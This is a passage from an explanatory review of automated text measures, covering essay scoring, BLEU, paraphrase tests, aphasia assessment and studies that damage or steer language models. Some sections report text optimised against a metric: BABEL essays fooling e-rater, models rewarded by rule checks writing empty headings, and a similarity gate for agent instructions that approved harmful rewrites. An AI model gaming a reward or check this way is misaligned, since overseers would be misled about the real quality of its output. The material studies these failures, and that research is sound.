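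Milder manipulation had less effect. In an earlier ETS experiment, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

### The test maker's detector

ETS responded by building a detector. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) collected 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 topics. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 out of 6. The 2016 version, which added features for coherence and grammaticality, gave more 3s on some tasks but still scored the essays far too high.

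The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish BABEL essays from real student essays with similar scores, using the same features e-rater had used to give the nonsense high scores. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays that had been held out of training.

The BABEL essays and the students' essays had different feature values, so the invariance argument doesn't explain e-rater's failure. On the measure of vocabulary sophistication, the two groups didn't overlap in any of the five tasks. Cahill and colleagues suggest that e-rater failed because of how it combines the values. It adds them up with fixed weights, so an essay keeps gaining points as its words become rarer, even when they are rarer than any student would use. The classifier could learn to treat such extreme values as suspicious.

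The classifier recognises BABEL's style, though, rather than the absence of meaning, so a program that wrote equally empty essays in ordinary student vocabulary could pass. The classifier flagged about 90 of 434,656 real test essays, and human graders had given nearly all of those the lowest score or marked them as unscorable. This suggests that false alarms are rare, but gives little indication of how many other incoherent essays the classifier missed.

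Perelman argues that the detector addresses no real problem, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can memorise long words and padding phrases, but he expects the detector would miss these. Cahill and colleagues accept that it covers only one kind of gaming and that essays mixing nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to identify. They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. It separated most BABEL essays from real ones on four of the five tasks. But this average doesn't depend on word order, so rearranging an essay's words into nonsense wouldn't change it.

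### BLEU and word order

Machine translation researchers have long had a similar dispute. BLEU, introduced in 2002, scores a translation by its overlap with one or more human translations, called references. Unlike Page's proxes, it takes some account of word order, because it counts matching runs of up to four words.

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn compare a flawed translation of a sentence about a prisoner with four reference translations. The flawed translation reads "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." It has 18 tokens, counting punctuation.

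| Length of run | Runs in the translation | Runs found in a reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |

The usual form of BLEU is the geometric mean of these four precisions, multiplied by a penalty for short output:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference closest to it in length, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the reference's length and c is the output's. Here both are 18, so BP is 1 and BLEU is 0.42. A repeated word counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in a single reference, which stops an output of "the the the the" from scoring well. Researchers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before computing the precisions.

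Of the sentence's 17 pairs of adjacent words, only 10 match a reference. Cutting the sentence at the other seven pairs leaves eight fragments, which can be rearranged without losing any matches. All 40,320 (8!) possible orders score at least 0.42, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". Replacing "when" and "taken", which match no reference, with "black" and "helicopters" would not lower the score either. Some translations in a 2005 evaluation had more than 10⁷³ such rearrangements.

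Papineni (2002), who helped design BLEU, writes that a high-scoring translation must match the references in length, word choice and word order. This is compatible with the fact that a translation's matched fragments can be rearranged without lowering its BLEU score, because the freedom to rearrange shrinks as the score rises. If every pair of neighbouring words matches the references, the translation is a single fragment and can't be rearranged this way. BLEU therefore constrains good translations much more tightly than poor ones, which is a problem for anyone studying damaged text.

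A sentence with a serious error can still score fairly high. With the original grass sentence as the only reference, the version with the nouns moved scores 0.51. The faithful paraphrase scores zero, because it shares no run of three words with the reference and one zero makes the whole product zero. Papineni (2002) treats single-word matches as a measure of adequacy, or how much of the content comes across, and longer matches as a measure of fluency. On that reading, "The grass pushes the boy and she falls on the girl" is fully adequate but somewhat lacking in fluency, whereas a reader would find it fluent but inadequate.

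### Pairs with the same words and different meanings

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests for this weakness with 108,463 pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, some with the same meaning and some without. One pair with different meanings is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

The researchers made the pairs with a program that swapped words or phrases of the same type, such as two adjectives or two place names, and kept the results that a language model rated as natural. Because swapping usually changes the meaning, they also translated sentences into German and back to get more paraphrases. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed.

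They then tested models that decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. The simplest model represents a sentence by its words and neighbouring word pairs. BERT, a language model from 2018, processes the whole sentence. The first two columns show accuracy on question pairs from the website Quora, before and after training on PAWS examples. The third shows accuracy for models trained and tested on Wikipedia sentences.

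| Model | Quora, before | Quora, after | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 29.0% | 30.0% | 55.8% |
| BERT | 33.5% | 85.0% | 90.4% |

A rule that always answers "paraphrase" would be right on about 31% of the Quora pairs, and the simple model did roughly as well. On the Wikipedia pairs, its accuracy matched the 56% or so that a rule would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". Training helped BERT because its input contained the relevant information. The simple model's input included which words were next to each other, but that apparently wasn't enough to determine who did what to whom.

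BERT did poorly before training on the word-swapped pairs because it had learned from ordinary Quora data that sentences with the same words mean the same thing. That is usually true in the Quora data, where 80% of roughly 1,000 natural pairs with exactly the same words were paraphrases. Among the pairs made by swapping words, only 33% were paraphrases for Quora and 12% for Wikipedia. How well word overlap tracked meaning therefore depended on where the pairs came from.

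### When counts do track meaning

Counts are useful for detecting lost meaning when the rate of loss depends on the feature values. If 30% of the texts with a certain set of values have lost their meaning, a rule based on those values can only assign each of them a 30% probability of loss. But if the rate is 3% for one set of values and 95% for another, counts are a good way to find the damaged texts.

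Counts track loss of meaning when the same breakdown causes both the odd counts and the loss. Suppose that after a lesion, 40 of a model's 100 answers repeat the same words. Of these, 38 are useless, and two are correct because the prompt asked for repetition. Another four answers are wrong in less obvious ways. A rule that flags low unique-word ratios would catch 38 of the 42 bad answers, with two false alarms. In a real example, Roll and colleagues' model wrote only punctuation without its Gate tables, so its word counts collapsed and it could no longer answer.

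The link also holds in student essays. Chikake and Mihailov (2026), in *A Hybrid Approach to Zero-Shot Cross-Corpus Essay Scoring*, computed 95 deterministic features for 17,307 school essays, including vocabulary measures, shares of word classes and the depth of the grammatical structure. They also had Qwen3, a 14-billion-parameter model, score every essay against 70 criteria. They trained the same kind of regression on the features and on the model's scores, then measured how well each regression agreed with human scores using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more.

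| Input | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|
| 95 text features | 0.719 |
| 70 sets of LLM scores | 0.658 |
| Both | 0.765 |

Counting beat the LLM scores and took under two hours on ordinary processors, compared with about 9,400 hours on graphics cards. A larger model might have beaten counting. A neural network trained directly on the essays had already reached 0.841. The study reports that 97.4% of the feature-based scores were within one point of the human score, but always answering 3 would achieve that for 86% of the essays.

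The number of content words was by far the most important feature, but removing all four length features lowered agreement only to 0.708, because other features carry much of the same information. The features predict the quality of an argument among students who were trying to write a good essay, but this doesn't mean they measure it, and fitting the regression took thousands of human scores.

### A new kind of failure

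A correlation between counts and meaning can disappear when outputs start to fail, or succeed, in a new way. Suppose a second lesion leaves vocabulary and grammar intact but makes the model confuse who did what in 42 of 100 answers. The rule that caught 38 of the 42 bad answers after the first lesion would catch none of these.

Callison-Burch and colleagues examined seven Arabic-to-English entries in the 2005 NIST evaluation, a yearly comparison of translation systems. Six were automatic systems of the same general design, and among these BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in human ratings of adequacy. For the seventh entry, English speakers chose between machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. Human judges ranked it first, while BLEU ranked it sixth. With all seven entries included, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation.

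One sentence from the evaluation, about an Iranian minister's plan to boycott a conference, shows how this happened. The edited translation had 24 words that matched the reference, but none of them were in its phrase for the boycott, "will not attend". A rival translation left out the boycott and had 27 matching words. The judges gave the edited translation 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy and the rival 3 and 2.

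Callison-Burch and colleagues conclude that BLEU is suitable for tracking small changes to one system or comparing systems of similar design, but not for comparing very different ones. By the same reasoning, a count that tracks meaning loss as one lesion becomes more severe may stop doing so when researchers lesion a different component. They would need to read some outputs from each kind of damage to check.

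The failure can also be harder to spot than a loop or a nonsense essay. Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China, on average, more than half a point higher than human graders did. The ETS researchers suggested that some students had memorised long passages in coaching schools. A memorised passage is grammatical and well organised, so its counts look good, but a person may notice that it doesn't answer the question.

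### Text optimised against the count

BABEL's designers knew which features e-rater used, so they could deliberately generate essays that had those features but made no sense. Training can have the same effect unintentionally. When Goldstein and colleagues rewarded a model only for passing rule checks, it ended up writing empty headings and repeated phrases. A model trained to maximise BLEU would probably degrade in a similar way.

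*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU as a judge on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Excluding ties, BLEU matched the user's choice 74.2% of the time when it used answers from five strong models as references. Always picking the longer answer matched 65.1% of the time, and two reward models, which are neural networks trained on human preferences, matched about 76% to 78% of the time.

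Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. It was above 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but 60.9% with one from a half-billion-parameter model, which is worse than choosing the longer answer. BLEU's success therefore depended on having a strong model's answer to every prompt. An answer that contains the right figure in the right format is more likely to share wording with a good reference.

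The researchers then trained three small models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns to favour those with higher rewards. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
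| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward gave the two Qwen models most of the improvement they got from the reward model, and it gave Llama slightly more. The comparison with a random reward shows that the gains didn't come from the training procedure alone. On two of three sets of factual questions, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B was also more accurate than the version trained with the reward model.

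The human evidence is more limited. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward model's in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. Those figures include ties, so the second author preferred the reward model's answer in the remaining 47.5%.

BLEU probably held up because it was hard to cheat under these conditions. Callison-Burch and colleagues could rearrange a translation without lowering its score because they knew which fragments matched. A model in training never sees the reference, so it can't tell which fragments to keep. Repeating a keyword satisfies many rule checks, but BLEU limits the credit for repetition and penalises short answers. Writing a good answer may therefore be the easiest way to share many four-word runs with a good reference answer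 the model hasn't seen.

The training was also brief, a single pass over 5,000 prompts, mostly from writing tasks. Earlier attempts to train weaker models on BLEU often led to unstable training and worse text. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed poorly with human preferences on mathematics, where one correct answer can take many forms. With longer training, a model might also learn a shortcut, such as using stock phrases that occur in most references, and its BLEU score would keep rising.

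After training with BLEU, 27% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies and 52% of Qwen2.5-3B's began with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the reference answers contained the word. The researchers suspect that training amplified a latent habit in the Qwen models. A script that counted opening words would have detected a large change in both models while their answers were improving.

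## What counts can say about clinical-style symptoms

A script can easily count replies that open with "Certainly!" because that habit consists of one particular word. Some of the TAB's symptoms are tied almost as closely to the form of the text, but others depend on what the writer meant, which may not be clear from the words alone.

### Which symptoms leave a countable mark

The table sorts 11 of the TAB's 19 symptoms, based on the examples that Roll and colleagues give to the LLM scorer. The counts in the last column are candidates, since the TAB uses the scorer for all of these symptoms.

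| Symptom | Example | Countable? | Possible count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perseverations | "The ball, the ball, the ball" | Yes | Words repeated in a row |
| Retracing | "The kite is the kite is flying." | Yes | Words repeated in a row |
| Short and simplified utterances | "I go store. I buy carrot." | Yes | Words per sentence |
| Omission of function words | "I going store." | Partly | Share of function words |
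| Neologisms (invented words) | "I need to buy a blorf from the store." | Partly | Words missing from a dictionary |
| Phonemic paraphasias (sound errors) | "I need coffah in the morning." | Partly | Non-words that resemble a real word |
| Off-topic | "I like ice cream." | Partly | Prompt-content recall |
| Anomia (difficulty finding words) | "I can't find the word for that." | No | – |
| Semantic paraphasias (wrong words) | "I used a fork to eat my soup." | No | – |
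| Empty speech | "You know, stuff and things." | No | – |
| Meaning unclear | "That thing was just... not right." | No | – |

A "yes" means only that the count can detect the form. The two sentences about the store and the carrot average three words each, but so do "We ate early. Everyone was tired." A low average shows that the sentences are short, but a reader still has to decide whether they are too simple for the task.

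Leaving out function words lowers their share of the text. In "I going store", one of the three words is a function word ("I"), while in "I am going to the store", four of the six are. A shopping list has none, although nothing is wrong with it. The collapsed text, which repeats "the" eight times, consists entirely of function words, so it would score as the opposite of a text that is missing them.

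A language model's own predictions can detect some missing words that such a count overlooks. In *Clinical efficacy of pre‑trained large language models through the lens of aphasia*, Cong, LaCroix and Lee (2024) measured the *surprisal* of each word:

surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

One study used GPT-2 to calculate the average surprisal of an utterance, which measures how unpredictable each word is given the words before it. "Okay let's something there to get everybody around it", which a person with aphasia said, lacks a main verb after "let's" and scored 6.26. "And they get married and live happily ever after", from a person without aphasia, scored 3.04, but part of that gap must come from the stock ending, which is easy for any language model to predict. Surprisal needs no rubric, but it isn't a surface feature because it depends on a language model's probabilities.

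A dictionary check flags invented words such as "blorf", but it also flags surnames, brand names and typing errors. For sound errors, a script could look for a real word with similar spelling, such as "coffee" for "coffah". If the error produces another real word, such as "boat" instead of "boot", the dictionary check misses it.

"I used a fork to eat my soup" is grammatical and uses only ordinary words, whether the speaker said "fork" by mistake for "spoon" or had no spoon and really used a fork. Even models trained to recover the intended word often fail. *Evaluating the utility of large language models* (Cong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that matched the target word identified by people in 50.7% of cases and had it among its five best guesses in 70%.

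Word lists don't reliably detect the other symptoms in this group. A list of vague words would flag "stuff and things", but also "Put your things in the car". A phrase list would flag someone who says they forgot a word, but miss someone who talks around it with "what you cut bread with". "Meaning unclear", which contributed most to the scored difference in the lesion study, is also in this group.

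The TAB's last symptom, "overall communication impairment", can't be computed from the others either, because raters are instructed to judge it independently rather than derive it mechanically from the other labels.

### What clinicians count

Aphasia researchers use surface features. In *Neural Predictors for the Generalization of Semantic and Phonological Treatment*, people with aphasia retold the story of Cinderella before, during and after treatment. Research assistants transcribed the recordings, and a program called CLAN (Computerized Language Analysis) extracted the features automatically.

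Common measures include the number of words, their variety and the mean length of an utterance, which is roughly a spoken sentence. Utterance length helps distinguish Broca's aphasia, with its short phrases, from Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but has little content. It doesn't help distinguish Wernicke's aphasia from healthy speech, because length doesn't measure content.

*Creating a Theoretical Framework to Underpin Discourse Assessment and Intervention in Aphasia* cites two reviews that identified more than 500 measures, and says it is often unclear which skill a measure evaluates. Therapists rarely use any of them in everyday practice, which Cong, LaCroix and Lee attribute to a lack of time and training.

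Some clinical measures of speech content look like counts but depend on a person's judgement. The best known is the *correct information unit*, which *The lesion correlates of impaired content word fluency during spoken discourse* describes as a well-established measure of how informative speech is. According to *Development and Real‐Time Clinical Application of New Transcription‐Less Discourse Assessment Approaches*, a word counts only if it is intelligible, accurate and relevant. If a picture shows a boy pushing a girl and a speaker says, "The boy is pushing the horse," a script counts six words, but a rater who can see the picture would accept at most five, because there is no horse.

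*Main concept analysis* applies a similar judgement to whole statements. Researchers first collect the statements that people without aphasia most often make about a story or picture. *Main Concept, Sequencing, and Story Grammar Analyses of Cinderella Narratives* describes how a rater then looks for each statement in a patient's account and scores it for accuracy and completeness. For the same picture, "The boy pushes" would be incomplete, and "The girl pushes the boy" would be inaccurate, an error that a word count would miss.

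These judgements seem to reflect something that matters in ordinary conversation. *Establishing Norms of Connected Speech Measures for Story‐Telling in Cantonese‐Speaking Adults* cites earlier work in which main-concept scores correlated with the ratings of untrained listeners. Some linguistic indices also correlated with those ratings, so counts have some relevance to how well people communicate.

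Scoring by hand is slow, and two groups have tried to automate it in different ways. Kurland, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of the Brief Assessment of Transactional Success in Communication in Aphasia*, compared main-concept scoring with a measure based on word counts. They studied 576 retellings of short video and audio clips by 24 people with aphasia and their conversation partners. The automated measure is the cosine similarity between the word counts of a retelling and those of the original narration:

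similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are how many times word i occurs in each text, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the count vectors a and b. A second version gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection.

Both methods were acceptably repeatable when participants retold the same stories about a week later. Main-concept scores were generally somewhat more stable, but the researchers found no evidence of a real difference. They tested only reliability and left validity for later work. Like other counts, the unweighted similarity can score nonsense above a faithful paraphrase. On the grass text, the absurd version with the nouns moved scores a perfect 1.00 against the original, while the faithful paraphrase scores 0.76.

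*Zero-Shot LLM-Based CIU Estimation in Aphasia* (Zhang and Ding, 2026) instead had eight language models count correct information units in the speech of people who had had a stroke. On one task, the best model's counts had a rank correlation of 0.615 with human counts. The correlation was 0.664 for the 26 people with mild aphasia and 0.19 for the 15 with moderate aphasia. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 15 people. If the drop is real, an automated judge may be least accurate on the speech that most needs assessment, and a researcher using one to assess badly damaged models would face the same problem.

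### Coherence and speech graphs in psychosis

Speech can become disorganised in psychosis, and researchers have tried to measure this automatically. One approach converts each sentence to a list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity between neighbouring sentences. Low similarity suggests that the speaker is jumping between topics.

High similarity between sentences doesn't guarantee that a text makes sense. The two sentences of the doubled text are identical, so their similarity is 1.00, and a model stuck in a loop would appear perfectly coherent by this measure. The measure also depends on length. A one-sentence answer has no neighbouring sentences to compare. If researchers report the lowest similarity in each text, longer texts tend to score worse, because each extra pair of sentences is another chance of a low value.

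In a *speech graph*, each distinct word is a point, and an arrow runs from each word to the next. The grass text has nine points and ten arrows. The doubled text has four points and, counting repeated arrows once, five arrows. A typical measure is the size of the largest group of words in which you can follow arrows from any word to any other.

The number of words in the largest group grows as a text gets longer. After the first five words of the grass text, "The boy pushes the girl", the largest group has three words: "the", "boy" and "pushes". After all 11 words, it has eight, because the text has returned to "the" after a longer run of words. Dividing every text into windows of the same size reduces this problem, as it does for MATTR.

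Speech graphs use word order, which most of the earlier counts ignore, but they can still fail to detect nonsense. Moving the nouns in the grass text changes the names on the points but not the pattern of the arrows, so the number of points, the number of arrows and the size of the largest group stay the same.

### Counting words in therapy messages

Psychologists have also built word counts for more abstract concepts, such as *linguistic distance*, the extent to which people step back from their immediate experience when they write about it. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs* (Abdou, Sahi and colleagues, 2025) compared a word count for linguistic distance with LLM ratings, using messages that 3,727 clients of the online therapy service Talkspace had sent to their therapists.

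The count is the average of two proportions:

- verbs in the past or future tense, out of all verbs
- pronouns other than "I", "me" and similar words, out of all pronouns

For the LLM ratings, the researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a definition of the concept and had it grade each message on a five-point scale. They averaged the five possible grades, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, so that the score didn't depend on randomly sampling one grade.

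The two measures correlated at 0.51, so they share about a quarter of their variation. Both rose over therapy, and on both, clients who wrote with more distance tended to have fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. The relationship with symptoms was stronger for the LLM ratings, but they still accounted for only 3% of the variation in symptoms. For changes within the same client over time, the two measures did not differ significantly.

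Abdou and colleagues then read messages on which the measures disagreed most. They paraphrased the examples for privacy and put both scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Message (beginning) | Word count | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| "My lawyer and accountant are puzzled by this situation." | 0 | 7.4 |
| "On Saturday, we slept in, went to yoga, and played cards" | 10 | 2.0 |

The count gives the first message the lowest possible score because its verbs are in the present tense and its only pronoun is "my". The second is cheerful and absorbed in events, but it scores higher because it uses "we" and the past tense. The LLM's scores seem more sensible here. The count was also undefined for messages without verbs (7.1% of the data) or without pronouns (9.4%), and the researchers left those out of the comparison.

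The LLM ratings of distance tended to be lower for messages with many words about feelings and anxiety. This may be appropriate, since someone overwhelmed by emotion isn't very distant from it. But the model may partly be rating mood, which would make its scores correlate more strongly with symptoms without measuring distance any better. Model size also mattered, and an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama gave small and inconsistent results.

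The LLM had a clearer advantage where no word list existed. With a new prompt, it rated how strongly therapists encouraged clients to take a step back, for example by asking them to imagine their unhappiness as a passing wave. Clients had fewer symptoms in periods when their therapists did this more. The therapists' own use of distant language had no such relationship with symptoms. Encouragement rose over the course of therapy, so the correlation doesn't show that encouragement reduced symptoms.

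### Fourteen features and a neural encoder

The October 2026 study *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* combines counts with a neural network to label damaged text. Its classifier sorts texts into five classes: healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, a combined class for two milder types, and *model scrambles*. Model scrambles are machine failures such as loops, stray brackets and strings of broken words.

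The researchers trained the classifier on 2,584 AphasiaBank transcripts and 259 model scrambles. In the transcripts, people with and without aphasia retell Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A neural network called an *encoder* turns each text into a list of 1,024 numbers, which the classifier combines with 14 text features. Ten are counts or ratios of counts, and the other four use a second encoder to measure the text's similarity to groups of transcripts.

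Unusually, the study reports how well its simple features match the clinical measures they are meant to reproduce. The table gives their correlations with CLAN's values on the human transcripts.

| Feature | Correlation with CLAN |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.993 |
| Number of utterances | 0.986 |
| Mean length of utterance | 0.968 |
| Words ending in "-ly" (for adverbs) | 0.618 |
| Open-class words divided by closed-class words | 0.095 |
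| Open-class words divided by all words | −0.050 |

The length measures match the measures they stand for almost perfectly, but the last two measures are nearly unrelated to theirs. *Closed-class* words are function words, and *open-class* words are the rest, mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The script treats every word outside a list of 101 function words as open-class, whereas CLAN's analysis uses parts of speech. The poor match matters because a high ratio of open-class to closed-class words is a common sign of missing function words, one of the main features of Broca's aphasia.

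The two failed features also duplicate each other. If the first ratio is r, the second is r / (1 + r), so they always rank texts in the same order.

The "-ly" count was meant to count adverbs, but in the sandwich transcripts, 73.2% of its matches were the word "jelly". A speaker who often mentions jelly therefore appears to use many adverbs. In the Cinderella story, the same rule would count "ugly" and "family". The feature for word fragments and stutters was zero for every human transcript, even though CLAN found word errors in 1,090 of them.

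One of the four similarity features has a coding error. It was meant to subtract a text's similarity to model scrambles from its similarity to healthy speech, but the code looked for the scrambles under a slightly wrong label, found none and subtracted zero. All these features are deterministic, but their output would not have revealed the faults. The researchers found them by comparing the features with an independent program and checking what the rules matched.

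Two features measure repetition by detecting a *repeated unit*, which is either a sequence that occurs several times in a row or a sequence of at least six words or punctuation marks that recurs anywhere in the text. Of the 259 model scrambles, 233 (90%) contain one. So do 536 of the 1,335 healthy transcripts (40%), because people repeat themselves when they speak. If a script flagged every text in these two groups that contains a repeated unit, only 30% of the flagged texts would be model scrambles.

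The 90% also partly reflects how the researchers chose the examples. An LLM judge first picked out likely scrambles using five criteria, and then a linguist and a clinician reviewed them. Three of the criteria were kinds of repetition, so failures without repetition were less likely to enter the collection.

The classifier was right on 83.3% of held-out texts that occur only once in the data, but it recognised only 38% of the Wernicke's aphasia transcripts. Overall accuracy may be lower for new speakers, because about 89% of the human test transcripts came from people who also appeared in the training data.

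### Agreement with experts

In the more demanding test, the researchers *steered* seven models by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity as the models wrote. The pattern is the average activity when a model reads transcripts from people with aphasia, minus the average when it reads transcripts from healthy people. Two experts then labelled 272 steered answers, some only as aphasic or not and the rest with one of the five classes.

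| Labeller | Matches at least one expert | Matches expert 1 | Matches expert 2 | Matches both, where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 65% | 53% | 62% | 62% |
| LLM judge (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 55% | 48% | 50% | 54% |

The experts agreed with each other on 80% of the answers, while the classifier agreed with one expert on 53% and with the other on 62%. The classifier matched at least one expert on 65%, but this figure isn't comparable with the 80% because it gives the classifier two chances on every disputed answer. Always giving the most successful single label for each type of question would have matched at least one expert 47% of the time.

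The two experts agreed on 80% of the answers. A labeller can match both experts on those answers but at most one on the rest, so its average agreement with them can't exceed 90%. The classifier averaged about 58%. It mislabelled 38% of the answers on which the experts agreed, so their disagreement explains little of its error.

The classifier's lead over the LLM judge comes almost entirely from the 77 answers that the experts identified as model scrambles. Its label matched at least one expert's on 51 of them, compared with 23 for the judge. On the remaining 195 answers, both matched an expert about 65% of the time. The classifier's training data included 259 examples of scrambles, while the judge received only the class names. A judge with definitions and examples might have done better.

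The experts' disagreements were also mostly about machine failures. Of their 43 disagreements on answers with five possible labels, 29 involved the scramble class. One expert used that label 50 times and the other 24. They disagreed more often about whether a clinical label was appropriate than about which type of aphasia the text resembled.

The experts later discussed their labels, and expert 2 changed 46, all to match expert 1's. With the revised labels, their agreement would have been 96%. The study rightly uses the earlier labels for its main figures, since agreement after a discussion doesn't show how far two people agree independently.

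One steered model began to tell the Cinderella story and then wrote "ok." over and over. Both experts called this a model scramble, but the classifier gave Broca's aphasia a probability of 0.96, and the LLM judge also chose Broca's aphasia. The loop should have shown up in the repetition features, so the classifier probably gave those features too little weight.

The researchers had also used the classifier to choose the settings that produced that answer. For each model, they picked the steering strength that made the classifier's score reach the target. On the answers used to choose the settings, the classifier labelled all 14 texts steered towards Broca's aphasia as Broca's, but the experts called nine of them model scrambles. Text selected for a high score can get that score because of weaknesses in the scorer, as BABEL's essays did.

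### Why a symptom label is not a diagnosis

Clinicians diagnose a type of aphasia partly by testing whether a person known to have brain damage can understand and repeat speech. AphasiaBank's labels come from such tests. The classifier learns which words tend to accompany each label, but a new text gives it no information about comprehension or brain damage.

A diagnosis should also hold when the same person does another task. The October study tested this by lesioning models. A search removed attention heads, the parallel units within each attention part, until the classifier gave the target type of aphasia a probability above 0.5. It then restored as many heads as it could without losing the effect. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, and experts agreed with 90% of the classifier's labels for the lesioned models' answers.

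When the same damaged models answered other prompts, only one of 184 scored answers showed the targeted type. Their language was still clearly worse overall. An LLM judge found a median of 2.7 TAB symptoms per answer, up from zero, and the models got four of 15 short questions right, down from 8.5. "Broca-like" therefore accurately described one answer but not how the model generally wrote.

Steering carried over better to prompts that weren't used to choose the settings. On those prompts, at least one expert saw the intended type in 65% of the Broca answers and 63% of the Wernicke answers, excluding model scrambles.

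Some of the labels may reflect little more than length. Asked how to make a sandwich, one model with 13 heads removed answered, "You have to ask for it!" The classifier called this answer Broca-like. It is short, but it is a complete sentence with no missing function words.

The search also helps explain why the October study found aphasia-like text where Roll and colleagues found mostly repetition and off-topic answers. Roll and colleagues scored whatever their lesions produced. The October study tried many combinations of heads and kept those whose answer the classifier accepted, so it could find text resembling Broca's aphasia even if damaged models rarely produce it.

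An undamaged language model can produce text that looks aphasic. Cong, Lee and colleagues asked one, GPT-4o-mini, to imitate speech with missing grammar, and about half of the human raters couldn't reliably distinguish its sentences from those of people with aphasia. The raters also agreed poorly with one another, probably because the excerpts were short, so the result doesn't show that the imitations were clinically accurate.

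Roll and colleagues write that TAB symptoms in a model "do not imply neurological dysfunction", and that the test is not suitable for diagnosing people either. They don't assign models to aphasia types such as Broca's or Wernicke's, because those categories may mean nothing for a system without a brain. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* uses these types, but treats its automated labels as aids rather than diagnoses.

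In medicine, a diagnosis can also help doctors choose a treatment. The October study tried something similar by removing the internal pattern for the relevant type of aphasia from each lesioned model. In 53 of 54 cases, the answer no longer resembled that type. Removing a random pattern had the same effect in 50 or 51 cases. The models also had not recovered, since the classifier now labeled 52 of the 53 answers as model scrambles.

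The researchers checked those 53 answers with two counts. An answer passed if its compressed size was at least a quarter of the original and if words on an English word list made up at least 80% of its characters, ignoring spaces. Thirty-five failed. All the undamaged models' answers passed, although the classifier had labelled the undamaged answer as a scramble in 13 of the 54 cases. The counts couldn't identify a type of aphasia, but they showed that the classifier overstated how much of the text was broken.

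## Combining counts with embeddings, LLM judges and human ratings

Measures are most useful together when they fail in different ways. In the October study, compressed size and an English word list revealed the classifier's mistake because neither depends on the classifier. Besides counts and judges, researchers can use three measures that rely on a language model but don't treat it as a judge: the similarity of two texts' embeddings, the output of an entailment model, and the likelihood of a text under a fixed reference model.

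All three are repeatable if the researcher *pins* the weights, which means using one exact saved version of the model for every condition. The same text then gets the same value, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. These measures still aren't scorer-free, because the value depends on what the model learned in training, which nobody can inspect as directly as a counting rule.

### Embeddings

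An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that an encoder produces for a text. Training pushes the encoder to give related texts similar lists. Researchers usually compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. In a lesion study, a script could compare each of the damaged model's answers with the undamaged model's answer to the same prompt, using the similarity between two answers from the undamaged model as the baseline.

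Embeddings are good at recognising a change of topic. *LexFlip* (2026) tests several embedding measures on French legal sentences, including BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words. One version of BERTScore gave an identical sentence 1.000 and an unrelated law 0.193. A sentence edited to say the opposite of the original scored 0.982. The reversal therefore used up only 2% of the range between "identical" and "unrelated":

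(1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193) = 0.022

The other embedding measures used between 2% and 4% of their range, and plain word overlap used 8%.

An added "not" causes the same trouble. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) takes two headlines with nearly the same meaning, one of which is "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and negates the other. Most of the embedding models it tests fail to rate the two original headlines as clearly more similar to each other than the second headline is to its negation.

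Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working system that relied on such scores. Its "drift guard" checks whether a rewritten instruction for an AI agent still means the same, and approves it if the cosine similarity is at least 0.60. Frias gave it 56 harmful rewrites that changed the meaning, and it approved them all. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.9608. A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped much, because 15 faithful rewrites scored from 0.87 to 0.99, and the harmful ones from 0.83 to 1.00.

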